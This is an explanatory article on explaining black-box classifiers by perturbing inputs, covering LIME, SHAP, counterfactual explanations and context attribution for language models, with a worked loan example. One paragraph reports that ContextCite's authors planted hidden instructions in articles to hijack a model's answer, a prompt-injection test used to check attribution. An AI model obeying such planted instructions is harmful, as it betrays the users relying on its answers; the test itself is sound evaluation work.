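# Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Perturbing Their Inputs

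## Explaining a classifier by changing its inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts emails, a diagnostic model sorts patient records, and a lender's model sorts applicants by whether they are likely to repay. Engineers usually build a classifier by training it on many past cases with known outcomes. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit those outcomes well.

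A classifier usually computes a score before it chooses a category. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a function that maps each input to a score between 0 and 1 for every category. The scores often add up to 1 and work as probabilities, though a cruder classifier gives 1 to a single category and 0 to the rest. A lender's model might give an applicant 0.9 for "will repay", and the lender might approve everyone above 0.5. The score is more useful than the decision to anyone studying the model, because a change to the application can lower the score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the decision.

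An input's features are the parts a person can change one at a time, such as an income figure, a word, or a patch of an image. A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more features to see how the output responds. These features need not be the quantities the model computes with. Many text classifiers turn words into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text by the words present in it and an image by its patches of similar pixels, which a person can remove or restore.

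All of this requires only black-box access, meaning that one can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside. Sometimes the owner keeps the inside secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention trade secrets and the worry that applicants will game the system. They also point out that a model's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, so opening it might not help a layperson much. Štrumbelj and Kononenko stress that a method that uses only inputs and outputs works on any classifier, so an organisation that replaces its model with a better one of another type can keep the same explanation software.

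Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of what people hope to learn from an explanation. In one medical dataset, the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome in both the training and validation data. A classifier could exploit this accidental correlation and score well on both. Someone checking its accuracy and raw predictions would not see the problem. An explanation listing the features behind a few of those predictions would include the ID number, and a doctor would know at once that something was wrong.

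### One prediction or the whole model

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) follows the customary distinction between global explanations, which cover a model's overall logic, and local explanations, which cover the reasons for its decision on one specific input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, explains why so much work went into local explanations. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so a single list of coefficients describes its behaviour on every input. A complex model has no such list, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. An extra £1,000 of income, for example, might matter a great deal for an applicant without savings and hardly at all for a rich one. The relationships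 are easier to describe for inputs close to one applicant's.

The best-known global measure is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, such as income, so that each person receives somebody else's value, then runs the model again and records how much its errors grow. The result is an average over the whole dataset, and any particular applicant may be far from it. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. To judge a whole model, they suggest looking at a selection of explained predictions, chosen to be representative. It is harder to say how far such a selection can support conclusions about the rest of the model's behavior.

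### Three steps

The methods differ in their mathematics but share a procedure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, all work by simulating the removal of features. They also found that three choices fully specify each method: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to record, and how to summarise the results. Their catalogue does not include the search for counterfactual explanations, but the same steps loosely describe that search too.

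- **Choose the changes.** The analyst decides which features to alter and what to put in their place. Removing a word from a text is easy. Removing an income is not, because most models cannot accept an input with a gap in it, so something has to stand in for the missing figure: a zero, an average, or a value drawn from background data, which are examples (often past cases) that supply the replacements.
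- **Query the model.** The analyst runs the changed inputs through the model and records the outputs. Usually that means the score for one category, though some methods record the size of the model's error instead.
- **Summarise the answers.** A few hundred changed inputs with a few hundred scores are not yet an explanation, and this last step condenses them into something a person can read.

In a counterfactual search the steps can run in a loop, with the answers so far guiding the next change, until the decision flips.

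The form of the explanation depends on the method. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the black box near one input, and returns a short list of features with their weights in that model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu. The list shows sneezing and headache as contributing to that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu.

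SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also gives each feature an attribution, a number for how much that feature contributed to a single prediction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the average prediction, which is the one to make when no feature is known. The attributions must add up to exactly the difference between that average and the actual score. Explanations in roughly this format are older than SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with the example of a *Titanic* passenger to whom a simple model gives a 67 per cent chance of survival, against 32 per cent for passengers in general. Only the passenger's sex (female) raises the prediction. Travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it only slightly.

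A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, that receives a different decision. It contains no weights. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They add that there may be several such changes for one person, and that the smallest is not always the most helpful, since some facts about a person are harder to change than others.

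### A loan model with four scores

A small model shows why the summary step is unavoidable. Suppose a lender's classifier uses two entries, income and savings, and an analyst can keep or blank each one. For one applicant, the scores for "will repay" are as follows.

| Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 |
| kept | blanked | 0.6 |
| blanked | kept | 0.3 |
| blanked | blanked | 0.2 |

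Income's contribution to the score of 0.9 depends on whether savings is known. If savings is kept, blanking income lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If savings is blanked, blanking income lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2, a difference of 0.4. Both are valid measures of income's contribution. Similarly, savings contributes 0.3 when income is known and 0.1 when it is blanked.

Using the same comparison throughout doesn't solve the problem either, at least if the contributions are supposed to add up. The two entries together raise the score by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Removing each entry from the full application gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9. Adding each entry to the blank application gives 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.5. The totals differ from 0.7 because 0.2 of the score appears only when both entries are present, and the table doesn't show how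 to divide that 0.2 between them. Any division is a convention, which may have good arguments for it but can't be confirmed by querying the model further. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME instead gets its weights from a line of best fit.

Removing one feature at a time, the obvious approach, sometimes fails completely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1 when at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so removing one at a time gives both a contribution of zero, even though together they determine the result. With both values hidden, the result would be 1 in three of the four possible cases. Knowing both values therefore raises the chance of a 1 from 3/4 to 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method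 considers every subset of the features and assigns each value half of this increase, or 1/8.

The computation needed to consider every subset grows exponentially with the number of features. Two features give four combinations, as in the table, but twenty give more than a million. Covert and colleagues say that every method needs some summary technique because of this growth. It is also why most methods query only a sample of the combinations in practice.

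A counterfactual explanation summarises the same four scores in another way. If the lender approves applicants above 0.5, blanking the savings leaves this one approved at 0.6, while blanking the income leads to a refusal at 0.3. The explanation would therefore report the change to income and leave savings out, even though savings did affect the score. (Real counterfactual methods mostly move a figure up or down instead of blanking it.)

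The choice of summary matters outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means both methods rank the features identically and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. Some of that disagreement comes from the summary rule and some from the earlier choice of what replaces a missing feature.

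The table also depends on that earlier choice, because "blanked" doesn't specify what replaced the missing figure. The score of 0.6 for income alone depends on what the analyst substituted for savings, and zero savings would probably give a different score from average savings. The value function is the rule that settles this by defining the model's output when only some of the features are known, and all four scores above depend on one.

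### Inputs that could not exist

A replacement value that is ordinary by itself can be absurd alongside the other inputs. An analyst might want to know how much a classifier of medical records relies on pregnancy status. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, observe that if the records also include the patient's sex, shuffling the pregnancy column will make the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model still scores the pregnant men, and those scores are included in the summary with the others.

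Each possible combination of feature values can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. Real cases do not fill that space evenly, because features depend on one another. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) quotes Fefferman and Mitter's hypothesis that "data tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold", which is roughly a surface, possibly curved, within the larger space. The data manifold is the region where real data lie, and inputs outside it, such as the pregnant man, are called off-manifold. Many off-manifold inputs are possible in principle but far from anything in the training data.

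There is no record of the right answer for inputs off the manifold, so it is unclear how to measure the model's performance there, as the same paper notes. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem affects SHAP as well as simple shuffling. Its examples of impossible data include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Scores from such inputs can badly distort an attribution, and a dishonest model builder can exploit them.

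### Where the methods came from, and where they are now

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's gains among its members. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces its use for feature importance back to Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001). Lipovetsky and Conklin wanted to compare the predictors in a linear regression. When predictors are correlated, the usual coefficients become unreliable, and a useful predictor can appear to make a negative contribution. They used the Shapley value to divide the explained variation among the predictors more consistently.

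Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the idea from whole models to single predictions. In 2009, with a co-author, they retrained the classifier on each subset of the features, which requires the training data and a lot of computation. Their 2010 method needs only black-box access to the existing classifier. It averages the classifier's output over replacement values for the ignored features, and it samples combinations instead of working through all of them.

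Ribeiro and colleagues followed with LIME in 2016. In their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning could use its explanations to pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME and three earlier Shapley methods, all produce explanations of the same form, a sum of contributions from the features. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy a certain set of desirable properties within that form. They gave the name SHAP to the resulting attributions and to the software for estimating them.

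Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, also in 2017, while writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. In their reading, the law contains no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, but companies could offer counterfactual explanations anyway, without disclosing their algorithms. These explanations were meant to help the person affected understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. The third aim has since grown into a research topic of its own, called recourse.

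Attribution is now common practice. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the dominant interfaces between complex predictive models and the people who use them. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe cooperative game theory, mostly through Shapley values, as a cornerstone of explaining models after training, although they doubt that the usual axioms justify it. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino call attribution tools "especially popular" among organisations that make decisions about people, but they think the outputs are unreliable because the tools' assumptions about the data rarely hold. Their example is the Apple Card, a credit card whose issuer appeared in 2019 to give women lower limits than men with similar profiles. Gender was not among the model's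 explicit inputs, so an attribution could not assign a number to it.

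## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME relies on the idea that a classifier's score can be roughly linear in a small region around one input, even if it varies in complicated ways over the full range of inputs. LIME samples inputs around that point and fits its surrogate, a linear model, to the black box's scores for them. It uses the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions.

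### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues start by describing the input in a second, simpler way, as a list of ones and zeros. An email with twenty different words becomes a list of twenty ones, and changing a one to a zero means deleting the corresponding word. The black box receives the email without the deleted words, not the list.

LIME draws each sample by randomly choosing how many parts of the input to keep, such as words or image patches, and then which ones. The black box scores the result, and LIME repeats this thousands of times. These queries take up most of the running time. Explaining one prediction of a random forest, in this case 1,000 decision trees that vote on the answer, took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples. Explaining one from Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

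Some samples differ from the original by a single word and others have lost almost everything. LIME therefore weights each sample $z$ by its distance $D$ from the original $x$, using an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A sample at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02 and hardly counts. The explanation is the surrogate $g$ that solves

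$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the sample $z$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ takes the surrogate's error on each sample, squares it, multiplies it by the sample's weight and adds up the results. The term $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The framework would allow small decision trees as surrogates, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and make the penalty infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. $K$ is thus a hard limit on the length of the explanation, and they set it to 6 or 10 in most of their experiments.

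Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take far too long, so LIME uses Lasso to select an approximate set of $K$. Lasso is a regression that penalises the total size of its coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. LIME then fits a least-squares model on the selected features to get the final coefficients.

### How text, images and tables become ones and zeros

For text, a zero deletes the word, and the distance is typically cosine distance, which compares the mix of words in two texts. For images, a zero greys out a patch. An explanation can refer only to these words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint doesn't belong to any patch, so no list of patches can explain the label.

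Tables take more work because a value such as income can't simply be deleted. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the procedure in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME divides each column into bins, four by default, that hold equal shares of the training data. For each new sample, it picks a random bin in every column and draws a number within that bin from a bell curve. The black box scores the resulting row. In the simplified description, a feature gets a one if its new value falls in the same bin as the original and a zero otherwise.

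If an applicant's income is in the second quarter of all incomes, LIME gives a coefficient for being in that quarter rather than any other. It codes incomes above and below that quarter as 0, so readers can't tell from the coefficient alone whether a raise would help the applicant. LIME also samples each column separately, so some samples combine values that don't occur together in real data.

### Fitting the loan table

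The loan model with two entries is small enough to fit by hand. Suppose the complete application gets a weight of 1, an application with one entry blanked gets 0.5, and the fully blank one gets 0.1. (These are round numbers that fall with distance, as the kernel's do.) Weighted least squares then gives

$$\text{score} \approx 0.067 + 0.56 \times \text{income} + 0.26 \times \text{savings}$$

where each entry is 1 if kept and 0 if blanked. If all four rows count equally, the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.20, with an intercept of 0.15.

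| Income | Savings | Actual score | Weight | Weighted fit | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 1 | 0.887 | 0.85 |
| kept | blanked | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.65 |
| blanked | kept | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.35 |
| blanked | blanked | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.15 |

Neither fit matches all four scores, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent the 0.2 that the entries contribute only jointly. The weights determine how large the error is on each row. With equal weights, the surrogate is off by 0.05 on every row. With the distance weights, it is close on the three nearer rows and 0.13 too low on the blank application, which has little weight. If the blank application's weight fell to zero, the coefficients would become 0.6 and 0.3, exactly the drops in score from removing each entry separately from the full application.

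So the choice of neighbourhood changes the explanation even though the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey ask, "Which neighbourhood is local?", and an analyst using LIME has to answer that question, knowingly or not. The limit on features also changes the explanation. With $K = 1$, LIME would drop savings and refit, and income's coefficient would fall from 0.56 to 0.52.

The weighted coefficients add up to 0.82, but the two entries together raise the score by only 0.7. Unlike SHAP, LIME does not require these totals to match, although SHAP can use the same kind of regression with different weights.

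### Tests on simple classifiers and on people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the surrogate resembles the black box by training classifiers simple enough to read, each using at most ten features for any one product review, and counting how many of those features LIME recovered. LIME consistently recovered more than 90 per cent of them for both logistic regression and decision trees. The decision trees were the harder test, because logistic regression is close in form to LIME's own surrogate.

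They also used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the test posts, but the explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On a new collection of Christian and atheist websites, the classifier scored 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6 per cent, but reached 69.0 per cent on the websites. Online workers who compared explanations of the two versions mostly picked the one that did better on the websites. They also mostly picked it when the explanations came from a cruder method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction flips, but less often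 than with LIME.

A smaller study in the same 2016 paper used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light area at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

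Of the 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent readers.

The second figure is a large change for such a small group. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, and almost half the students had already suspected the snow. LIME was also well suited to this fault, because its explanations consist of patches of the picture and snow fills whole patches. The same students would not have been able to see a fault like the sepia tint using LIME.

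### How the kernel width can hide a feature

A linear function is a good test for LIME because the right answer is obvious. It multiplies each feature $j$ by a fixed slope $a_j$ and adds up the results, so an explanation ought to reflect the slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for such a function, LIME's coefficients settle on definite values as the number of samples grows. Their formula for those values simplifies to

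$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}})$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the kernel-weighted average of the feature among samples that fall in the same bin as the original input, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among the samples that don't.

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, and because the slope appears in the formula, LIME gives that feature a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The bracket is a problem because it depends on the bins and the kernel width, not on the model. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight additional irrelevant features. The two features in the function matter equally, but with a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for them are about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappears while the first remains.

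The coefficient disappears because the average scores inside and outside the bin are equal. Suppose a score rises steadily with income and the applicant's income is in a middle bin. Samples below the bin score lower than those inside it, and samples above the bin score higher. The kernel width determines how much each group counts. At one particular width the two groups can balance, so leaving the bin doesn't change the average score, even though every pound of income affects the score. The formula also implies that the coefficient changes sign as the kernel width passes this value. Not every input has such a width, but an analyst cannot tell from the explanation alone whether her kernel width is close to one.

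Garreau and von Luxburg prove their theorem for bell-shaped data with no limit on the number of features. They expect such a limit to make vanishing coefficients more likely, if anything. They also measure distance between the actual values, while the standard software compares the lists of ones and zeros. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that changing the number of bins can cause the same cancellation and erase a meaningful feature of a linear model. Text seems less vulnerable. In the experiments of *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), widening the kernel barely changed the explanations of linear models, which makes sense if bins cause the problem, since a word is either present or absent. The paper's theoretical predictions became doubtful at small kernel widths.

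Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the surrogate usually gets the score wrong even at the input being explained. When they repeated the $10x_1 - 10x_2$ experiment 100 times, the errors centered on a nonzero value, so more samples would not have removed them. They advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

### Running LIME twice

Every call to LIME draws new samples, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. Garreau and von Luxburg ran the method 20 times on the ten-feature function, with 10,000 samples each time. The coefficients scattered around their theoretical values, and the eight irrelevant features received coefficients near zero instead of exactly zero. The results were similar for a linear model of Boston house prices, with 1,000 samples per run. Their bound on the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound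 takes four times as many queries. They conclude that, with enough samples, repeated explanations of a linear model will not switch from one feature to another.

The number of samples LIME needs depends on the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the distance weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but a narrow kernel can make it less robust because few samples then carry much weight. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off between stability and fit. Regression coefficients are harder to estimate precisely when the inputs vary little, so a wider kernel gives more stable explanations. But a wider kernel also means that one straight line has to approximate more of a curved function, so the fit gets worse. Experiments on a toy dataset showed both trends.

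Agreement between repeated LIME runs is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Widening the kernel can make the runs agree, but the explanation may then describe a much larger region around the prediction than the analyst intended. Fixing the random seed makes them agree perfectly, but only because every run uses the same random samples.

### Deleting sentences from a language model's context

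LIME needs an input with removable parts and a numerical output that can change when they are removed. A language model that answers questions from supplied documents meets both requirements. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) treat each sentence of the documents as a feature and ask which ones led the model to write a particular statement. These may not be the sentences that support the statement. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high attribution even if nothing in the documents supports what the model wrote.

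ContextCite deletes a random subset of the sentences and computes the probability that the model would write the same statement from the rest. It repeats this for perhaps 32 subsets. A linear model's predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so ContextCite converts each probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It then fits a Lasso, whose coefficients are the attributions. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need the probability of a given text, so a service that returns only generated text would not be enough.

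Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no distance kernel. Every subset is equally likely to be sampled and has equal weight, as in the equal-weight column of the loan table. Each coefficient is therefore roughly a sentence's average effect when about half the other sentences are missing, which may differ from its effect in the complete document.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and ContextCite uses 32 subsets. An ordinary regression can't find 98 coefficients from 32 results. The Lasso can give an answer because it favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this suits the problem, since in summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, usually only a handful of sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted individually.

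To measure fidelity, they delete new random subsets of sentences, predict the effect of each deletion by adding the attributions of the remaining sentences, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including one based on attention weights (internal numbers that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones), across three datasets and two models. The measure is lenient, though. Both fits of the loan table ordered the four applications correctly, so both would get a perfect rank correlation of 1 even though they disagree about how much income matters.

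As a stricter check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles to hijack the model's answer, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. However, some of the test sets were tiny (one had 20 cases and another 22), and an instruction that takes over an answer is about as strong as a feature can be. When the instruction added only one wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer, ContextCite sometimes ranked it second or third. In one apparent failure, ContextCite attributed the model's refusal to summarise an article about a town in New York to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, but the model refused to discuss that article even without the planted text.

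Results are more mixed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares how well ContextCite and attention-based scores trace a result back through a conversation. It measures this with F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the TauBench conversations, ContextCite led on two of the four models, 55.3 to 52.3 and 54.0 to 50.0, and attention led on the other two.

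ContextCite needs dozens of queries for every new statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that does most of this computation in advance. AT2 uses 2,000 training examples with 32 deletions each to learn how reliably each of the model's attention components predicts the effect of a deletion. After those 64,000 runs, attributing a new statement takes less than half as long as one run of the model, and the results are about as good as those of a surrogate fitted separately to that statement with many deletions. But AT2 needs the attention weights, so it works only for someone with access to the model's internals.

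More fundamentally, a linear surrogate cannot represent passages whose effects depend on one another. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, so that a model's score for the right answer is 1 with either and 0 with neither, as in the "1 OR 1" example. Fitting a line to the four combinations with equal weights gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5. A reader would conclude that deleting one sentence lowers the score by half, when deleting only one has no effect. *SPEX* (2025) adds terms for combinations of features to the surrogate and assumes that only a few combinations matter. On inputs too long for older methods that test every combination, it was significantly more faithful than methods that give one number per feature. In a context of 128 sentences, it picked out three that human annotators had marked as belonging together. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up that aims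 to use fewer queries, SPEX was the first robust method of this kind to handle about 1,000 features.

Other researchers prefer to measure the effect of deleting one passage at a time from the complete context. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers several ways to approximate these effects with less compute, such as running a smaller model in place of the large one, and describes ContextCite as another approximation of them. ContextCite's scores match the deletion effects only when passages don't interact, so they differ in the loan table, where the entries do.

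Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates for modern language models have no formal guarantee of accuracy, and they prove one for their own method. Estimating every one-at-a-time effect with an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes a number of model evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. The guarantee holds only if the model's output responds smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out, a condition they found plausible in tests on a model with one billion parameters. The method also needs the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with small changes to the input). It computes them by working backwards through the network, which black-box access does not allow.

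## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

Income and savings together add 0.7 to the loan score. SHAP divides exactly that amount between them, so its attributions can't add up to 0.82 as LIME's coefficients did. It divides the amount using the rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for teams of people.

### Sharing a team's earnings

Suppose a team of $M$ players earns some total, and someone knows what every smaller group of those players would have earned without the rest. A player's Shapley value, as Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, is what the player adds on joining the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. In symbols, player $i$ receives

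$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group without player $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is what it would earn alone. The bracket is the amount that player $i$ adds to group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. They can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, the players after $i$ can arrive in $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders, and the whole team has $M!$.

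For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is what they produce together. The value function $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. When no features are known, it is the average prediction. In the loan table, the blank application's score of 0.2 serves as this value. The two entries can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Income adds | Savings adds | Total |
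|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Savings first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Every order starts at the blank application and ends at the full one, so every row adds up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and so does the average.

### The axioms

Other rules might seem as fair as averaging over orders, but a theorem shows that this rule, the Shapley value, is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The first is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Symmetry gives equal attributions to two features that always add the same amount to the same group. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the score.

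The fourth axiom is linearity. If one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each feature's attribution in the combined model must be the sum of its attributions in the other two. Multiplying a score by a constant must multiply the attributions by the same constant.

The loan model shows why these conditions leave no freedom. Writing 1 for a known entry and 0 for a blank one, its four scores are exactly

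$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.4 \times \text{income} + 0.1 \times \text{savings} + 0.2 \times \text{income} \times \text{savings}$$

Linearity lets us treat each term as a separate model. In the term with income alone, savings is a dummy and gets nothing, so by completeness income gets the whole 0.4. Likewise, savings gets the whole 0.1 of its own term. The last term adds 0.2 only when both entries are present, so the two are interchangeable and by symmetry each gets 0.1. The totals are again 0.5 for income and 0.2 for savings. The same argument works for any number of features, because any table of scores breaks down into one term for each group of features, and each term is split equally among the group's members.

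Lundberg and Lee reached the same values from slightly different requirements. They required a form of completeness and an attribution of zero for any feature missing from the original input. They also required consistency, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, the feature's attribution must not fall. Any other method that explains a prediction as a sum of feature contributions therefore breaks completeness or consistency. LIME's surrogate for the loan model breaks completeness because it gives 0.887 for an application that the model scores at 0.9.

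In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, the Shapley value of income is 0.1 for an applicant who earns £10,000 more than average. For an applicant who earns the average, it is zero regardless of the coefficient.

### Kernel SHAP

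The formula doesn't look like a regression, but Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the analyst changes its weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, still fits a sum of separate terms to the scores of inputs with features removed. It drops the limit on the number of features and replaces LIME's distance kernel. An input that keeps $s$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

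$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where $\binom{M}{s}$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ features. With ten features, an input that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and an input that keeps five gets about 0.0014. The weights are symmetrical, whereas LIME's fall steadily as an input loses more features. At $s = 0$ and $s = M$ the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the software forces the line to pass exactly through the average prediction and the actual one, which guarantees completeness.

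For any two features, we can compare the score when the first is added to a group of the other features with the score when the second is added instead. The least-squares solution sets the gap between the two features' coefficients to a weighted average of these score differences, and Kernel SHAP's weights make every group size count equally. The gap between the features' Shapley values is the same average. Since the coefficients also have the correct total, each one must equal its feature's Shapley value.

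In the loan model there are no other features to group, so there is only one difference, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The two numbers that differ by 0.3 and add up to 0.7 are 0.5 and 0.2. The resulting line fits the full and blank applications perfectly, but it is 0.1 too high on both of the others. LIME tries to keep such errors small near the original input. Kernel SHAP accepts them, since its aim is the right division of the total. (The equal-weight fit in the previous section has the same coefficients, 0.50 and 0.20, but only because there are two features. With three or more, the two regressions generally disagree.)

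Economists already knew a version of this result. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) credit Charnes and co-authors with proving it in 1988. Lundberg and Lee say they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper.

### The cost of every subset

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for each of the $2^M$ subsets of $M$ features. There are about a billion subsets for 30 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Each score may take many runs of the model if the analyst averages over many replacement values for the missing features.

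The older sampling method puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's output, and averages over many such orders. Kernel SHAP instead scores a random sample of subsets and fits its linear model to those scores. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that direct sampling, as in the older method, uses each score to estimate at most two attributions, while the regression estimates all of them jointly. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older method to reach a given accuracy.

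A sampled SHAP explanation can still change from one run to the next, as a LIME explanation can. Completeness doesn't help detect this, because Kernel SHAP forces the attributions to add up to the right total even when they are badly undersampled.

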